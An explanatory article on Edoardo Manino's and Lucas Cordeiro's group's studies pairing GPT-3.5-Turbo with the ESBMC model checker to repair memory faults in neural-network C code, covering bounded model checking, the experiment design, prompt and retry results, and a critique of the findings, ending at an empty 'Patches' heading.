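# Edoardo Manino's studies of large language models in formal software verification

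## What did Manino study, and how does a formal verifier check code?

Edoardo Manino is a Lecturer in AI Security at the University of Manchester. According to the university's profile, *Edoardo Manino*, his main subject is the automated verification of neural networks, which uses software to prove that a trained network has a desired property for every input in a given range. He previously worked in Bayesian machine learning, the field of his 2020 doctorate at Southampton. Much of his work since then has been with Lucas Cordeiro, who started ESBMC, an open-source tool that finds errors in programs or proves their absence. Manino's entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Edoardo Manino* (2026), lists work on two ESBMC versions that competed in the international software verification competition, a study of components of Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture, and NeuroCodeBench,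 a collection of neural networks in plain C for testing software verifiers. His latest work is on neural networks. In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) compute guaranteed ranges for the values inside a network, so that it can run on encrypted data without corrupting its output. The slides of Manino's May 2026 talk, *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, also cover neural controllers for physical systems.

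Only one publication in the dblp list, which runs to January 2026, combines a large language model (a program trained on text that can write and rewrite source code) with a formal verifier. In this technical report, *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification* (Charalambous, Manino and Cordeiro, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo generated candidate repairs for faulty C programs, and the verifier ESBMC checked them. Manino's other papers on language models, about reconstructing a model's input from its output and testing whether models treat language consistently, belong to a different line of research.

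Cordeiro's group has published several better-known studies of language models and verifiers without Manino. *A New Era in Software Security* (2023), by Tihanyi, Jain, Charalambous, Cordeiro and others, presents ESBMC-AI, the repair system on which the 2024 report builds. ESBMC's project page lists a 2024 paper by Pirzada, Bhayat, Cordeiro and Reger that uses language models to propose loop invariants, statements that hold before a loop and after each pass through it. Wang, Farrell, Cordeiro and Zhao wrote SpecVerify, a study of using language models to check software against its requirements, according to the references in *The 4/δ Bound* (2025).

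### Why pair a language model with a verifier

A language model generates code that resembles the code in its training data. This process does not establish that the code is correct, and repeating the same request may produce different code. A verifier can reject a program and show exactly how it fails, but someone still has to fix the program.

Tihanyi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether there was a problem in a small C program that sets x to 77, y to the cube of x, and z to the square of y. It found none. When they asked about overflow directly, the model responded that z was 208,598,234,889 and that a 32-bit integer could hold this value, although the maximum for a signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647. (The multiplication was also wrong, though Tihanyi and colleagues call it correct. With y at 456,533, z should be 208,422,380,089.) ESBMC located the overflow in the line that computes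 z. When they added ESBMC's report to the prompt, the model switched to a wider integer type, and ESBMC found no violation in the new version.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the paper notes that more advanced ones might get this case right. Pairing a model with a verifier still makes sense with better models, because any model's patch is only a proposal, and the verifier's check does not depend on how the patch was produced. The check's value depends on which property the verifier tests and how far it searches.

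### Bounded model checking

ESBMC stands for Efficient SMT-based Context-Bounded Model Checker. Cordeiro began it as a doctoral researcher at Southampton and first presented it in 2009, as Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) recount in *ESBMC*, a survey of the tool. ESBMC started as a fork of CBMC, an older model checker for C, and now also accepts C++, Python, Rust, Solidity and several other languages.

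Its basic method, bounded model checking, treats a program as a system that moves between states. A state consists of the current position in the program (the program counter) and the current values of all variables. Executing a statement causes a transition from one state to the next. A test follows one sequence of states for one choice of inputs, while a bounded model checker describes all sequences up to a chosen length k in a single logical formula.

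To build the formula, ESBMC first translates the source code into a simpler form made of assignments, conditions and jumps. It then unrolls each loop: it replaces the loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, each guarded by the loop's condition. Next it gives every assignment a fresh variable name, so that successive values of i become i₀, i₁, i₂ and so on. An instruction such as "add one to i" thereby turns into an ordinary equation, i₁ = i₀ + 1. Finally it adds the claim that something goes wrong. In the notation of Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ESBMC v7.6*, the result is:

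I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬φ(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ))

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". I(s₀) requires s₀ to be a state in which the program can start. Each T requires a legal transition from one state to the next. The property φ should hold in every state, so the last bracket requires at least one state to violate it. The whole formula describes a real execution of at most k steps that violates the property.

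ESBMC passes this formula to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. (SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories; the theories allow formulas to include integers, arrays and floating-point numbers as well as true and false.) If such values exist, the formula is satisfiable and the program can fail. The values describe a failing execution, called the counterexample. For the sample program on ESBMC's project page, the tool lists the value of each pointer after each memory request, shows that the second pointer is null, and identifies the line that then tries to write through it.

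An unsatisfiable formula means that no execution of k steps or fewer violates the property, but a longer one still might. ESBMC addresses this with incremental bounded model checking and k-induction. Incremental bounded model checking raises k in stages, and the solver reuses results from one depth at the next. K-induction is a form of mathematical induction whose base case is the check just described. Its inductive step assumes that the property has held for k states in a row, reachable or not, and tries to prove that it must hold in the next one. If the base case and inductive step both succeed, the property holds for executions of any length. The inductive step can fail even for a correct program, because the assumption may include states that the program never reaches.

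Charalambous and colleagues sort programs into three groups by ESBMC's verdict: safe, unsafe and unknown. These correspond to answers defined in SV-COMP's *Call for Participation*, the rules of the international competition. A program is safe if no path through it violates the specification, and unsafe if some path does. "Unknown" covers every run in which the tool reaches neither answer, whether it crashes, runs out of memory or runs out of time. The 2024 report used it for programs on which ESBMC exceeded a limit of 300 seconds. Such a program may be correct or faulty. The competition deducts 32 points for declaring a faulty program safe, the mistake verification researchers fear most, and 16 for a false alarm. An unknown scores zero.

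In bounded model checking, ESBMC prints "verification successful" when it finds no violation up to the bound. This result covers the whole program only if no execution goes past the bound.

### A four-element array

A short C program shows the difference the bound makes:

```c
int main(void) {
    int a[4] = {3, 1, 4, 1};
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i <= 4; i++)
        sum += a[i];
    return sum;
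}
```

C numbers array elements from zero, so the four elements are a[0] to a[3]. The loop reads these in its first four passes. After the fourth pass, i becomes 4, the condition i <= 4 is still true, and a fifth pass reads a[4], outside the array. An ordinary test could easily miss this because C does not check array bounds when a program runs, and the program may add whatever number is in the neighbouring memory and continue.

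The verifier checks the property φ that every read of a[i] has an index from 0 to 3. If it unrolls the loop four times, the formula contains reads at i₀ = 0, i₁ = 1, i₂ = 2 and i₃ = 3, all of them legal. No values can make the "something goes wrong" part true, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the verifier finds no fault. With a fifth copy of the loop body, the formula also contains a read at i₄ = 4. This read is reachable under the loop condition and violates φ, so the formula is satisfiable. The counterexample is the execution in which i reaches 4 and line 5 reads past the end of the array.

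Changing the condition to i < 4 removes the fault. The loop now stops after four passes, when i reaches 4. A bound of four therefore covers everything the program can do, so the verifier can report "safe" without limiting the claim to a certain depth.

A verifier can guard against the first run's misleading result by adding an unwinding assertion, which checks that the loop has finished when the copies run out. With a bound of four, the original program would fail that check. Users sometimes turn it off to save time or to avoid failure reports about long loops. Tihanyi and colleagues turned it off in their repair experiment and used a loop bound of one, settings that miss a fault that first appears on a fifth pass.

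The program above has only one execution, so unrolling it by hand is easy. The method becomes useful when inputs vary. If the four numbers came from a user, the formula would treat them as unknowns, and one query to the solver would cover all 2¹²⁸ combinations of four 32-bit integers. The fault is also realistic. Charalambous and colleagues planted faults in their programs by making small mutations, and they give replacing "less than" with "less than or equal" as an example.

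### Memory safety and what a network computes

Reading past the end of an array is a violation of memory safety. SV-COMP splits this property into three conditions:

- Every release of memory is valid, which rules out freeing the same block twice.
- Every use of a pointer is valid, which rules out null pointers and reads or writes outside an array.
- The program never loses track of memory it has reserved. Losing track of it is a memory leak.

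These definitions rest on assumptions about the machine. SV-COMP's rules let a verifier assume that a request for memory always succeeds. ESBMC's sample program fails verification because ESBMC also checks the case where the request returns a null pointer. Under the competition's rule, the line flagged in the counterexample would be legal.

In the 2024 report, ESBMC checked only memory safety. The programs it checked, which the title calls "AI code", were C implementations of neural networks, with arrays of trained weights and loops that multiply and add them. The term does not mean code written by an AI. ESBMC-AI's main dataset, FormAI, does consist of AI-generated C programs, on ordinary subjects such as table games and string manipulation.

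Handling memory correctly and computing the right output are separate requirements for a network's code, and a program can meet either one without the other. Properties about correct output relate inputs to outputs. The 2024 report gives the example of a Hopfield network, a type of recurrent network, that should restore a pattern of all ones. The property is that the output matches the original pattern whenever noise has flipped at most three entries of the input.

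Output properties are also much harder to check, partly because they depend on the details of computer arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, discuss Softsign, a function that divides x by one plus the absolute value of x. Mathematically, it never decreases as x grows, but rounding in 32-bit arithmetic can make it decrease. Its value is 0.9375 at 15 and roughly 0.9374999 at about 15.0000029. A verifier that checks the C code has to account for every such rounding. Manino and colleagues ran eight leading verifiers on 912 examples of neural network code with properties of this kind. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11%, a wrong one on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

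ESBMC did considerably better on memory safety in the 2024 report, though it still returned "unknown" for many programs. It probably did better because the positions at which a network's code reads its arrays usually depend on the network's fixed shape, and hardly at all on the floating-point numbers passing through it. Memory safety also suits automatic repair because nobody has to decide what it means for each new program. In the abstract of a seminar, the University of Manchester's *AI Security* (2025), Manino argued that formal methods are the key to several problems in AI safety and security, provided that people can agree on an unambiguous specification. The C language supplies one for a double free or an out-of-bounds read, but someone has to write one for the output of a neural network.

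## How was the repair experiment built, and how often did one attempt succeed?

Charalambous and colleagues wanted a large collection of faulty neural network code for training and testing repair tools. Existing collections held only a few hundred programs, so they enlarged one of them, *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023), which contained 32 small networks and 607 properties with known answers. The tools onnx2c and keras2c had converted the networks into plain C of the kind that runs on microcontrollers. Mainstream machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch combine several programming languages, which makes them poorly suited to automated verification.

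### From 505 programs to 81,129

Each neural network program in NeuroCodeBench pairs a network with one property of its output. The 2024 report started from 505 of these programs: 295 controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), 97 networks that approximate a polynomial, 79 Hopfield networks and 34 networks that estimate probability densities. The original NeuroCodeBench paper lists 507 programs in these categories, and the two counts differ by one in each category. Charalambous and colleagues deleted the statements expressing these properties because they were interested only in memory safety.

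They then planted faults with Mull, a tool for mutation testing, which programmers normally use to find out how good their tests are. As Denisov and Pankevich explain in *Mull it over* (2019), the tool makes many slightly altered copies of a program, called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. If the tests still pass, they have missed the alteration. Mull's *Supported Mutation Operators* lists alterations such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal", plus with minus, "equal" with "not equal", and an instruction that adds one to a variable with one that subtracts one. Charalambous and colleagues, who had no tests to evaluate, saved each mutation as a patch and applied it to the original file to produce a new program. This gave them 81,129 programs, about 160 times as many as they started with (the report has "around 80x").

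These programs are less varied than one might expect from their number. The 296 reinforcement-learning properties in NeuroCodeBench concern only three networks, according to Manino and colleagues. Without the property statements, programs built on the same network may be identical or nearly identical, and so may their mutants. According to a footnote in the 2024 report, the dataset may contain some duplicates.

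A mutation does not always cause a memory fault. The wrong loop condition in the four-element array program above causes one, but changing `sum += a[i];` to `sum -= a[i];` would only give a wrong total. ESBMC therefore had to classify the mutants as safe, unsafe or unknown.

Charalambous and colleagues published results for 25,952 programs, or 32% of the dataset, and do not explain how they chose them. ESBMC reached a verdict less often on the Hopfield and polynomial networks than on the probability-density and reinforcement-learning networks, but it was faster when it did. The researchers suggest that the conversion tool might explain the speed difference, because keras2c produced the first two types and onnx2c the other two. Hopfield networks had the fewest safe verdicts, possibly because these recurrent networks feed their output back in as input, which means more loops to unroll.

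### Why memory safety was easier to check

ESBMC had performed poorly on the original output properties. In slides that Manino and colleagues presented in December 2023, it gave 255 correct verdicts, 177 wrong ones and 175 unknowns. They blamed the wrong verdicts on missing support for C's mathematical library and the unknowns on the size of the programs, and suspected other hidden bugs. In their later study, they traced a surge of wrong "safe" verdicts in the 2022 and 2023 versions of ESBMC to one such bug, a mistake in its implementation of k-induction. The settings in the 2024 report select incremental bounded model checking instead. Output properties are still difficult. On the 912 examples in the enlarged NeuroCodeBench, the 2024 version of ESBMC solved 162 with no wrong verdicts, the 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with none wrong.

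Deleting the output properties removed the hardest part of the task, because memory safety hardly depends on the numbers a network computes. Most verifiers also discard code that cannot affect the property they are checking (called slicing), so ESBMC could probably ignore much of the arithmetic.

Charalambous and colleagues conclude that ESBMC is relatively efficient at finding memory faults in neural network code. Their claim is about how often and how quickly it reached a verdict. Manino and colleagues could count the wrong verdicts on the original properties because those came with known answers. The mutants had only ESBMC's own labels, so the report has no error rate for memory safety.

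### Was the code unfamiliar to the model?

The authors chose neural network code partly because language models often do worse on material unlike their training data. They give two arguments that GPT-3.5-Turbo had not been trained on anything like it. The first is that NeuroCodeBench only became public in late 2023. This is convincing, since OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page gives the model's knowledge cutoff as September 1, 2021.

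The second is that mutation makes the programs look very different from existing software. This is much weaker, because a mutation changes only a few characters. A paper on keras2c came out in 2021, so similar code may also have been available before the model's training cutoff. Charalambous and colleagues did not run the same prompts on ordinary C programs, so their results cannot show whether unfamiliarity made repair harder.

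### The 144 prompts

The repair experiment used 100 programs drawn at random from the dataset. A later experiment in the report reused "the 100 samples that the previous experiments used", so all the prompts were probably tested on the same programs. GPT-3.5-Turbo had one attempt at each program. Its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, stayed at the default of 1.0.

The prompts came in three styles. The older ESBMC-AI prompt, from the group's 2023 work, is long and strict. It tells the model that ESBMC is always correct, asks for a null check on every memory allocation, and demands source code only. The simple prompts are a sentence or two long, such as "Fix the source code" followed by the code. The role-playing prompts begin by assigning the model one of six roles:

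- a programmer with 1 million years of experience
- a senior software engineer
- an automated code repair tool
- an artificial intelligence that specializes in repairing C programs
- the smartest human in the universe
- a dog

The last two were controls. Each role appeared in a short template and in a longer one with an added instruction to output only the corrected code.

The prompts also varied in how much code they contained. Many of the programs were too long for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which can process about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Some prompts included only the line where ESBMC had located the fault. Others included the largest window of code that would fit, with about 90% of its lines before the fault and 10% after.

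Finally, some prompts contained no verifier feedback, while others contained either ESBMC's short error report or the full counterexample. The simple and role-playing prompts placed this feedback before the code in some versions and after it in others. Together, these choices gave 144 prompts and 14,400 runs:

| Style | Prompts without feedback | Prompts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Older ESBMC-AI | 0 | 4 |
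| Simple | 4 | 16 |
| Role-playing | 24 | 96 |
| Total | 28 | 116 |

### Four measures of success

Charalambous and colleagues first used Visual Studio's automatic language detector to check whether the model's output was C. It usually was, though the detector had trouble recognizing single lines.

Next, they counted how many characters the output had in common with the input, ignoring spaces. Since each fault came from a tiny change, a good repair should copy almost everything else. Single lines matched fairly well, but when given a window of code, the model often returned just a few lines around the fault. A close match does not mean that the repair worked, because a line that comes back unchanged matches perfectly and still contains the fault.

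For the third measure, they put the patch back into the original program and tried to compile it. For the fourth, they ran ESBMC on the patched program and counted a success only if the tool verified it. A timeout therefore counted as a failure.

The table gives the results for the last two measures. For windows of code, every patch that compiled also passed verification, so one column covers both measures. The last three rows regroup the runs by feedback. The report identifies the roles in its results only by number, so the names here are based on the assumption that the numbers follow the order of its list.

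| Prompts | One line: compiled | One line: verified | Window: compiled and verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older ESBMC-AI | 63.0% | 0% | 1.50% |
| Simple | 16.91% | 4.25% | 1.25% |
| Programmer, 1 million years | 61.25% | 5.50% | 0.25% |
| Senior software engineer | 61.41% | 5.83% | 0% |
| Automated code repair tool | 31.8% | 6.75% | 1.58% |
| AI that repairs C programs | 56.3% | 8.25% | 2.16% |
| Smartest human | 38.9% | 10.3% | 1.16% |
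| Dog | 52.0% | 10.5% | 1.25% |
| No feedback | 54.9% | 5.32% | 0.14% |
| Feedback before the code | 41.7% | 9.57% | 1.32% |
| Feedback after the code | 40.0% | 7.10% | 1.82% |

Repairs from the window prompts almost always failed to compile. Any lines the model left out of its answer disappeared from the program, and its output limit may have forced it to leave some out. OpenAI lists a maximum output of 4,096 tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a quarter of its total limit of 16,385. If a window took up most of the available space, the model could not have returned all of it. These results are therefore weak evidence on whether seeing more code helps a model understand a fault. A fairer test would have included the window but asked only for the corrected line.

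With the older ESBMC-AI prompt and one line of code, 63% of patches compiled, the highest share of any group, but none passed verification. Compiling is weak evidence of a repair, because a C compiler accepts an out-of-bounds read as long as the code is well formed. If the model had returned `sum += a[i];` unchanged, the program would have compiled and failed verification in the same way. The prompt's only specific instruction was to add null checks, which do not fix an index that is too large. The paper does not examine why this prompt failed, so it is unclear how often the model returned the line unchanged or added a null check.

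### The best prompt and the dog

The most successful prompt repaired about 18% of the programs. It used the longer role-playing template with the role "Automated code repair tool", one line of code, and the full counterexample placed before the code. With windows, the best prompts repaired 4%, and their roles were the automated repair tool and the dog. These figures do not match the report's summary of its verification results, which gives the best setting a success rate of less than 10%. Even on average, two of the roles repaired more than 10% with one line of code.

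On average, the "Dog" role scored 10.5%, ahead of "Automated code repair tool" at 6.75% and both human-expert roles. Charalambous and colleagues conclude that giving the model a role helps but that the choice of role hardly matters. It is doubtful that the results show a role helps, because the role-playing prompts differed from the simple ones in other ways. Half of them told the model to output only code, and none of the simple prompts did. Any explanation around the model's answer could stop the program from compiling, which may be why the simple prompts did so badly on that measure. To isolate the effect of the role, the experiment would have needed to include the same templates without it.

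Research on other tasks also gives little reason to expect expert roles to help much. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found that expert roles usually improved performance or made no significant difference, while irrelevant details about the role could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), detailed expert roles improved answers in five of eight categories of open-ended tasks, but coding was not one of the five. Expert roles made models less accurate on multiple-choice knowledge questions.

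### Did verifier feedback make repairs worse?

Charalambous and colleagues write that, to their surprise, feedback from the verifier "makes the performance worse". Some of their measures support this. With feedback, the model's output matched the original code less closely, and one-line patches compiled about 41% of the time, compared with 54.9% without it.

But feedback helped to remove the fault, which is the purpose of a repair. With one line of code, the share of verified repairs rose from 5.32% without feedback to 9.57% with feedback before the code and 7.10% with feedback after it. Without feedback, about 10% of the patches that compiled passed verification, compared with 23% and 18% with feedback before and after the code. With windows of code, the share of verified repairs rose from 0.14% to 1.32% and 1.82%, respectively. The best prompt overall included the full counterexample.

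The array program illustrates how feedback could lower the compilation rate while raising the repair rate. ESBMC reports the line where the illegal read happens, `sum += a[i];`, but the mutation is in the loop condition on the line before. Without feedback, a model receives only the reported line and can't tell what is wrong with it. If it returns the line almost unchanged, the program compiles but the fault remains. An error report about the array's bounds gives the model a reason to add a check on `i`. That might fix the program, but a larger edit also creates more opportunities for mistakes in the C code. This would also explain why the output matches the original less closely with feedback, though the authors did not test it.

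Charalambous and colleagues repeated the experiment without backticks, the marks that usually enclose code in a prompt, and the results support part of this reading. With one line of code, 5.21% of the patches passed verification without feedback, 7.67% with feedback before the code and 5.10% with feedback after it. So feedback before the code helped in both runs, and feedback after the code helped only in the first. The second run gives no new evidence about windows, because its percentages are identical to those of the first run in every column. At a temperature of 1.0, such a match would be very unlikely to happen by chance, and it seems more likely that the team reused or copied the earlier figures.

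The report found no significant difference between the short error report and the full counterexample, but later work on a different task found a large one. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a language model answered questions about what a machine must do under a set of requirements, and a solver checked the answers. Accuracy was 55.4% without feedback, 58.5% when the model learned only that its answer was wrong, 80.0% when it was told which requirements were violated, and 98.5% when it was also given a counterexample. Counterexamples for neural network code are very long, which may have made them less useful to GPT-3.5-Turbo.

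Many studies of feedback also give the model another try, and *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) warns against confusing the benefit of feedback with the benefit of retrying. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), for example, the share of correct proofs rose from 56.4% to 79.7% with verifier feedback, but the first figure covers only first responses and the second covers proofs selected after revision. The 144-prompt experiment avoids this problem because the model had one attempt whether or not it received feedback.

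GPT-3.5-Turbo may also have been too weak to make full use of what ESBMC reported. *VeriPilot* (2026) compared it with GPT-4o and GPT-5 at repairing hardware designs written in Verilog, and the stronger models gained more from evidence about the fault. Repeating the 2024 experiment with a newer model would test whether this also holds for neural network code. An exact repeat is probably no longer possible, because OpenAI scheduled the original model version for shutdown on October 23, 2026, according to *Deprecation notice*, a post on its developer forum.

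## Did repeated attempts help, and what does a verified repair prove?

The best single-attempt prompt repaired about 18% of the programs, so Charalambous and colleagues next let GPT-3.5-Turbo try again after a failure. They used the repair loop from ESBMC-AI, which has four steps:

1. ESBMC checks the program. If it finds no fault, the loop stops with a success.
2. Otherwise, ESBMC-AI builds a prompt from the faulty code and ESBMC's error report.
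3. The language model returns a patch, and ESBMC checks the patched program.
4. If the check fails, the new code and the new error report go into another prompt. The loop gives up after a set number of attempts, in this case five.

The team ran this loop on the same 100 programs. The prompts showed only one line of code, because a large window would have left no room for later attempts. To save space, they also contained ESBMC's short error report instead of the full counterexample.

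There were five prompts. One was the older ESBMC-AI prompt. Two were the best role-playing templates from the first experiment, which have the same instructions but differ in whether the code or ESBMC's report comes first. The last two were these templates with added guidelines telling the model to read the error and prefer a one-line repair.

### Three kinds of history and five temperatures

After a failed attempt, the next prompt can include some record of what the model has already tried. Suppose that, in the four-element array program, the model first returns `sum += a[i];` unchanged and then tries `sum += a[i + 1];`, which also reads past the end. The team compared three ways of writing the third prompt:

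- **Latest only:** the model sees `sum += a[i + 1];` and the error report for it, and nothing earlier.
- **Oldest first:** the model sees the original line and both patches in the order they occurred, each with its error report.
- **Newest first:** the model sees the same messages in reverse, so the original line comes last. The team hoped this would stop the model from drifting too far from the original code.

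They tested each format at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. A language model gives every possible next token a score z, and the temperature T controls how these scores become probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A low temperature increases the most likely token's advantage over the others. If "<" is four times as likely as "<=" at a temperature of 1.0, it is 32 times as likely at 0.4 and only about 2.9 times as likely at 1.3. The formula does not work at 0, so the model picks the token with the highest score instead. The same prompt then nearly always produces the same response, so a retry can only help if the prompt has changed. With the latest-only format, a model that returns the line unchanged will receive the same prompt again and probably give the same answer until its attempts run out.

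### What the team found

The best result rose from about 18% to about 25%. The oldest-first format repaired the most programs, followed by latest-only, with newest-first far behind. Most oldest-first repairs came on the first attempt. In the latest-only runs, the second attempt repaired about as many programs as the first, but the third repaired far fewer. The newest-first runs repaired no programs after the second attempt.

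Temperature mattered most in the runs that put the oldest messages first, which did better at low temperatures because more of their first attempts succeeded. The newest-first runs did slightly better at high temperatures and repaired nothing at a temperature of 0. One sentence in the appendix gives the opposite trend for both message orders, probably by mistake, since the detailed results there agree with the main text. Charalambous and colleagues recommend three attempts, with the oldest messages first and a temperature of 0.

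### Did the retries cause the improvement?

The detailed results at temperature 0 cast doubt on this. In the oldest-first runs, the code-first and report-first templates tied for the most repairs. They repaired the same programs, though with different patches. The code-first template needed up to three attempts, while the report-first template made all its repairs on the first attempt and none of its retries succeeded.

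The report-first template had also produced the 18% result in the earlier experiment. If the 25% figure refers to these tied runs, as the text implies, this template improved by seven percentage points without help from retries. Between the two experiments, the temperature had dropped from 1.0 to 0 and the short error report had replaced the counterexample. The lower temperature is the more likely cause, since first attempts in the oldest-first runs succeeded less often as the temperature rose. Retries did help the code-first template, but only enough to match the report-first one.

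The improvement may also be partly luck. With 100 programs, Wilson's method gives a 95% confidence interval of 11.7% to 26.7% for a result of 18%, and 17.5% to 34.3% for a result of 25%. If the experiments had used separate sets of programs, the interval for the difference would run from about −4 to +18 percentage points, which includes zero.

Because both experiments used the same programs, a sharper test would compare how many only the loop repaired with how many only the single attempt repaired. The net gain of seven would pass the usual 5% significance threshold only if the loop missed no more than one of the programs that the single attempt had repaired. Charalambous and colleagues do not give these counts. Any near-duplicates among the 100 programs would further weaken the evidence, because they would add little new information.

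The team also picked the best settings after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate how well those settings work. The loop experiment had 75 combinations of prompt, history and temperature, and 20 remain after leaving out the older prompt and the two weaker formats. If all 20 had a true success rate of 18% and their results varied independently, the best would be expected to score about 25% by chance. This calculation overstates the problem, because results on the same programs tend to vary together. The 18% figure may also be inflated, because it was the best result from 72 one-line prompts. However, a template chosen for a lucky result usually does worse when tested again, and this one did better, which is some evidence of a real improvement.

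Whatever its cause, the improvement was small for so many extra attempts. If every attempt had an independent 18% chance of success, three attempts would repair 45% of the programs and five would repair 63%. The actual figure of 25% suggests that the model kept failing on the same programs. The one-line format may partly explain this, because a retry still does not show the model a mistake on another line, such as the array program's loop condition.

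### The formats differed before there was any history

There is no history to show on the first attempt, so the three formats should give the model the same information. At temperature 0, they should also produce almost the same results, but they did not. With the report-first template, the oldest-first runs made all their repairs on the first attempt, while the newest-first runs made none. The code-first template tied for the best result with the oldest messages first but repaired nothing in the latest-only runs.

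Something else must have differed between the runs. It may have been a bug that Charalambous reported in ESBMC-AI's issue list in April 2024. In latest-only mode, the tool did not use the source code and ESBMC's output unless they were in the initial prompt, and a model could hardly repair code it never received. It is unclear whether this bug affected the published runs, and it would not explain the newest-first results. In those runs, the tool may have reversed the order of the opening instructions along with everything else.

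The recommendation to show the oldest messages first therefore has little support. This format produced the most repairs, but mainly because of attempts where the model had no earlier patches to learn from. A fair comparison would give all three formats the same first prompt and then count how many of the remaining programs each one repaired.

The advice to stop after three attempts is better supported, since later repairs were rare. It may not suit every prompt, though. The code-first template with added guidelines still produced a few repairs on what appears to be the fourth attempt, while the report-first template produced none after the first.

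### A verified repair can give the wrong answer

ESBMC checked the patches only for memory faults, so it had no way to notice if one changed the network's output.

The array program should add 3, 1, 4 and 1 and return 9. ESBMC reports the line `sum += a[i];`, and these are four possible replacements for it:

| Replacement | Memory safe? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `if (i < 4) sum += a[i];` | Yes | 9 |
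| `sum += a[i % 4];` | Yes | 12 |
| `sum += a[0];` | Yes | 15 |
| `;` | Yes | 0 |

All four replacements would count as verified repairs. The first skips the illegal fifth read and gives the right answer. The second uses the index's remainder after dividing by 4, so the fifth pass adds the first element again. The third adds the first element five times. The last removes every read, including the illegal one.

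In a neural network, a line like this might add up the weighted inputs to a neuron. A patch that skipped or repeated some of these inputs would change the neuron's value and perhaps the network's final output. The one-line format makes such patches more likely, because the model often has to work around a mistake it can't see or edit.

The text-matching measure described earlier does not solve this problem, because small edits can have large effects. Replacing `a[i]` with `a[0]` changes one of the line's ten characters but gives a result of 15. The correct patch adds seven characters, so a measure that penalizes additions would rate the wrong patch as the closer match. The team also applied this measure to the patches in general, so it does not show how closely the verified ones matched.

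In earlier work, Tihanyi and colleagues checked ESBMC-AI's patches in two more ways. They calculated each patch's cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the code, to detect large departures from the original program. This would not help with the array, because the three wrong patches leave the complexity at 2, while the correct one raises it to 3 by adding a branch. The second check, a review of every patch by at least one human expert, was more useful. Charalambous and colleagues report no such review, so some of their verified repairs may have broken the network. Timeouts counted as failures, so some correct repairs may also have been missed.

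A successful check probably covers the repaired program's whole execution, because ESBMC's search depth had no fixed limit and the loops in this kind of code usually have a fixed length. If it does, and ESBMC itself is correct, the program is memory safe. The listed settings include no check for arithmetic overflow, so a patch could introduce an overflow unnoticed.

### Could ESBMC have checked the output too?

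The 2025 study by Manino and colleagues suggests that restoring the output properties after the repair and rerunning ESBMC would rarely have worked. Their enlarged benchmark has 912 tasks, 450 with a true property and 462 with a false one. The tasks range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task.

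The average of 11% correct verdicts hides a steep decline with size. The eight verifiers solved 42% of the tasks on single network layers, but far fewer of those on the four types of network that Charalambous and colleagues had used:

| Type of network | Tasks | Average solved by eight verifiers | Solved by ESBMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial approximation | 96 | 6.6% | 6 |
| Hopfield | 80 | 5.9% | 0 |
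| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 0 |
| Probability density | 35 | 0% | 0 |

The 2024 competition version of ESBMC solved 6 of these 507 tasks. ESBMC would have timed out on almost every repair if the repair experiment had also required it to prove the output property.

The tools also gave wrong verdicts. Of their 1,018 definite verdicts, 225 (22%) were wrong, though these made up only 3% of all results because the tools usually gave no verdict. All but ten of the wrong verdicts were false alarms, which would make a repair loop reject a good patch and send the model looking for a fault that does not exist. In the other ten, the tools declared a faulty program safe, which would make the loop accept a bad patch. Almost all the wrong verdicts came within the first few seconds, so a fast verdict is not necessarily a reliable one.

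Other versions of ESBMC have also reported faulty programs as safe, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake. All ten wrong verdicts from the 2025 version were of this kind. In the 2022 version, which had the k-induction bug, 234 of 584 "safe" verdicts were wrong.

These error rates do not apply to memory safety. Many of the false alarms came from mathematical functions, which have little effect on where a program reads and writes. The benchmark's rules also exclude programs with buffer overflows, so the study could not measure how often verifiers miss them. To measure this, researchers would need a set of neural network programs with known memory faults.

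Ordinary testing is a simpler way to catch repairs that change the output. The team made every faulty program by altering a working one, so they could have run the repaired and original programs on the same inputs and compared the results. A few inputs would probably expose a patch as crude as `sum += a[0];`. The polynomial networks have a single input, so the comparison could even be exhaustive. Manino and colleagues ran these networks on every 32-bit floating-point number from −2 to 3 to establish the correct answers for their benchmark.

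## What have later studies found with newer models and other verification tasks?

The 2024 report covers one old model and one task, repairing memory faults. In later studies without Manino, Cordeiro's group and others have used newer models to write loop invariants, specifications and translations as well as patches.

A verifier compares a program with a specification and takes both as given. How well it can check a language model's work therefore depends on what the model wrote:

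| The model writes | Errors the verifier can catch | Errors that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| A patch | The fault is still there, or the patch adds another fault of a kind the verifier checks | The program is safe but gives wrong answers |
| A loop invariant | The statement is false, or too weak to prove the property | None, if the verifier itself is correct |
| A specification | The code violates the specification as written | The specification is not what people meant |
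| A translation | The translated program has a fault | The original has a fault that the translation lacks |

### Patches

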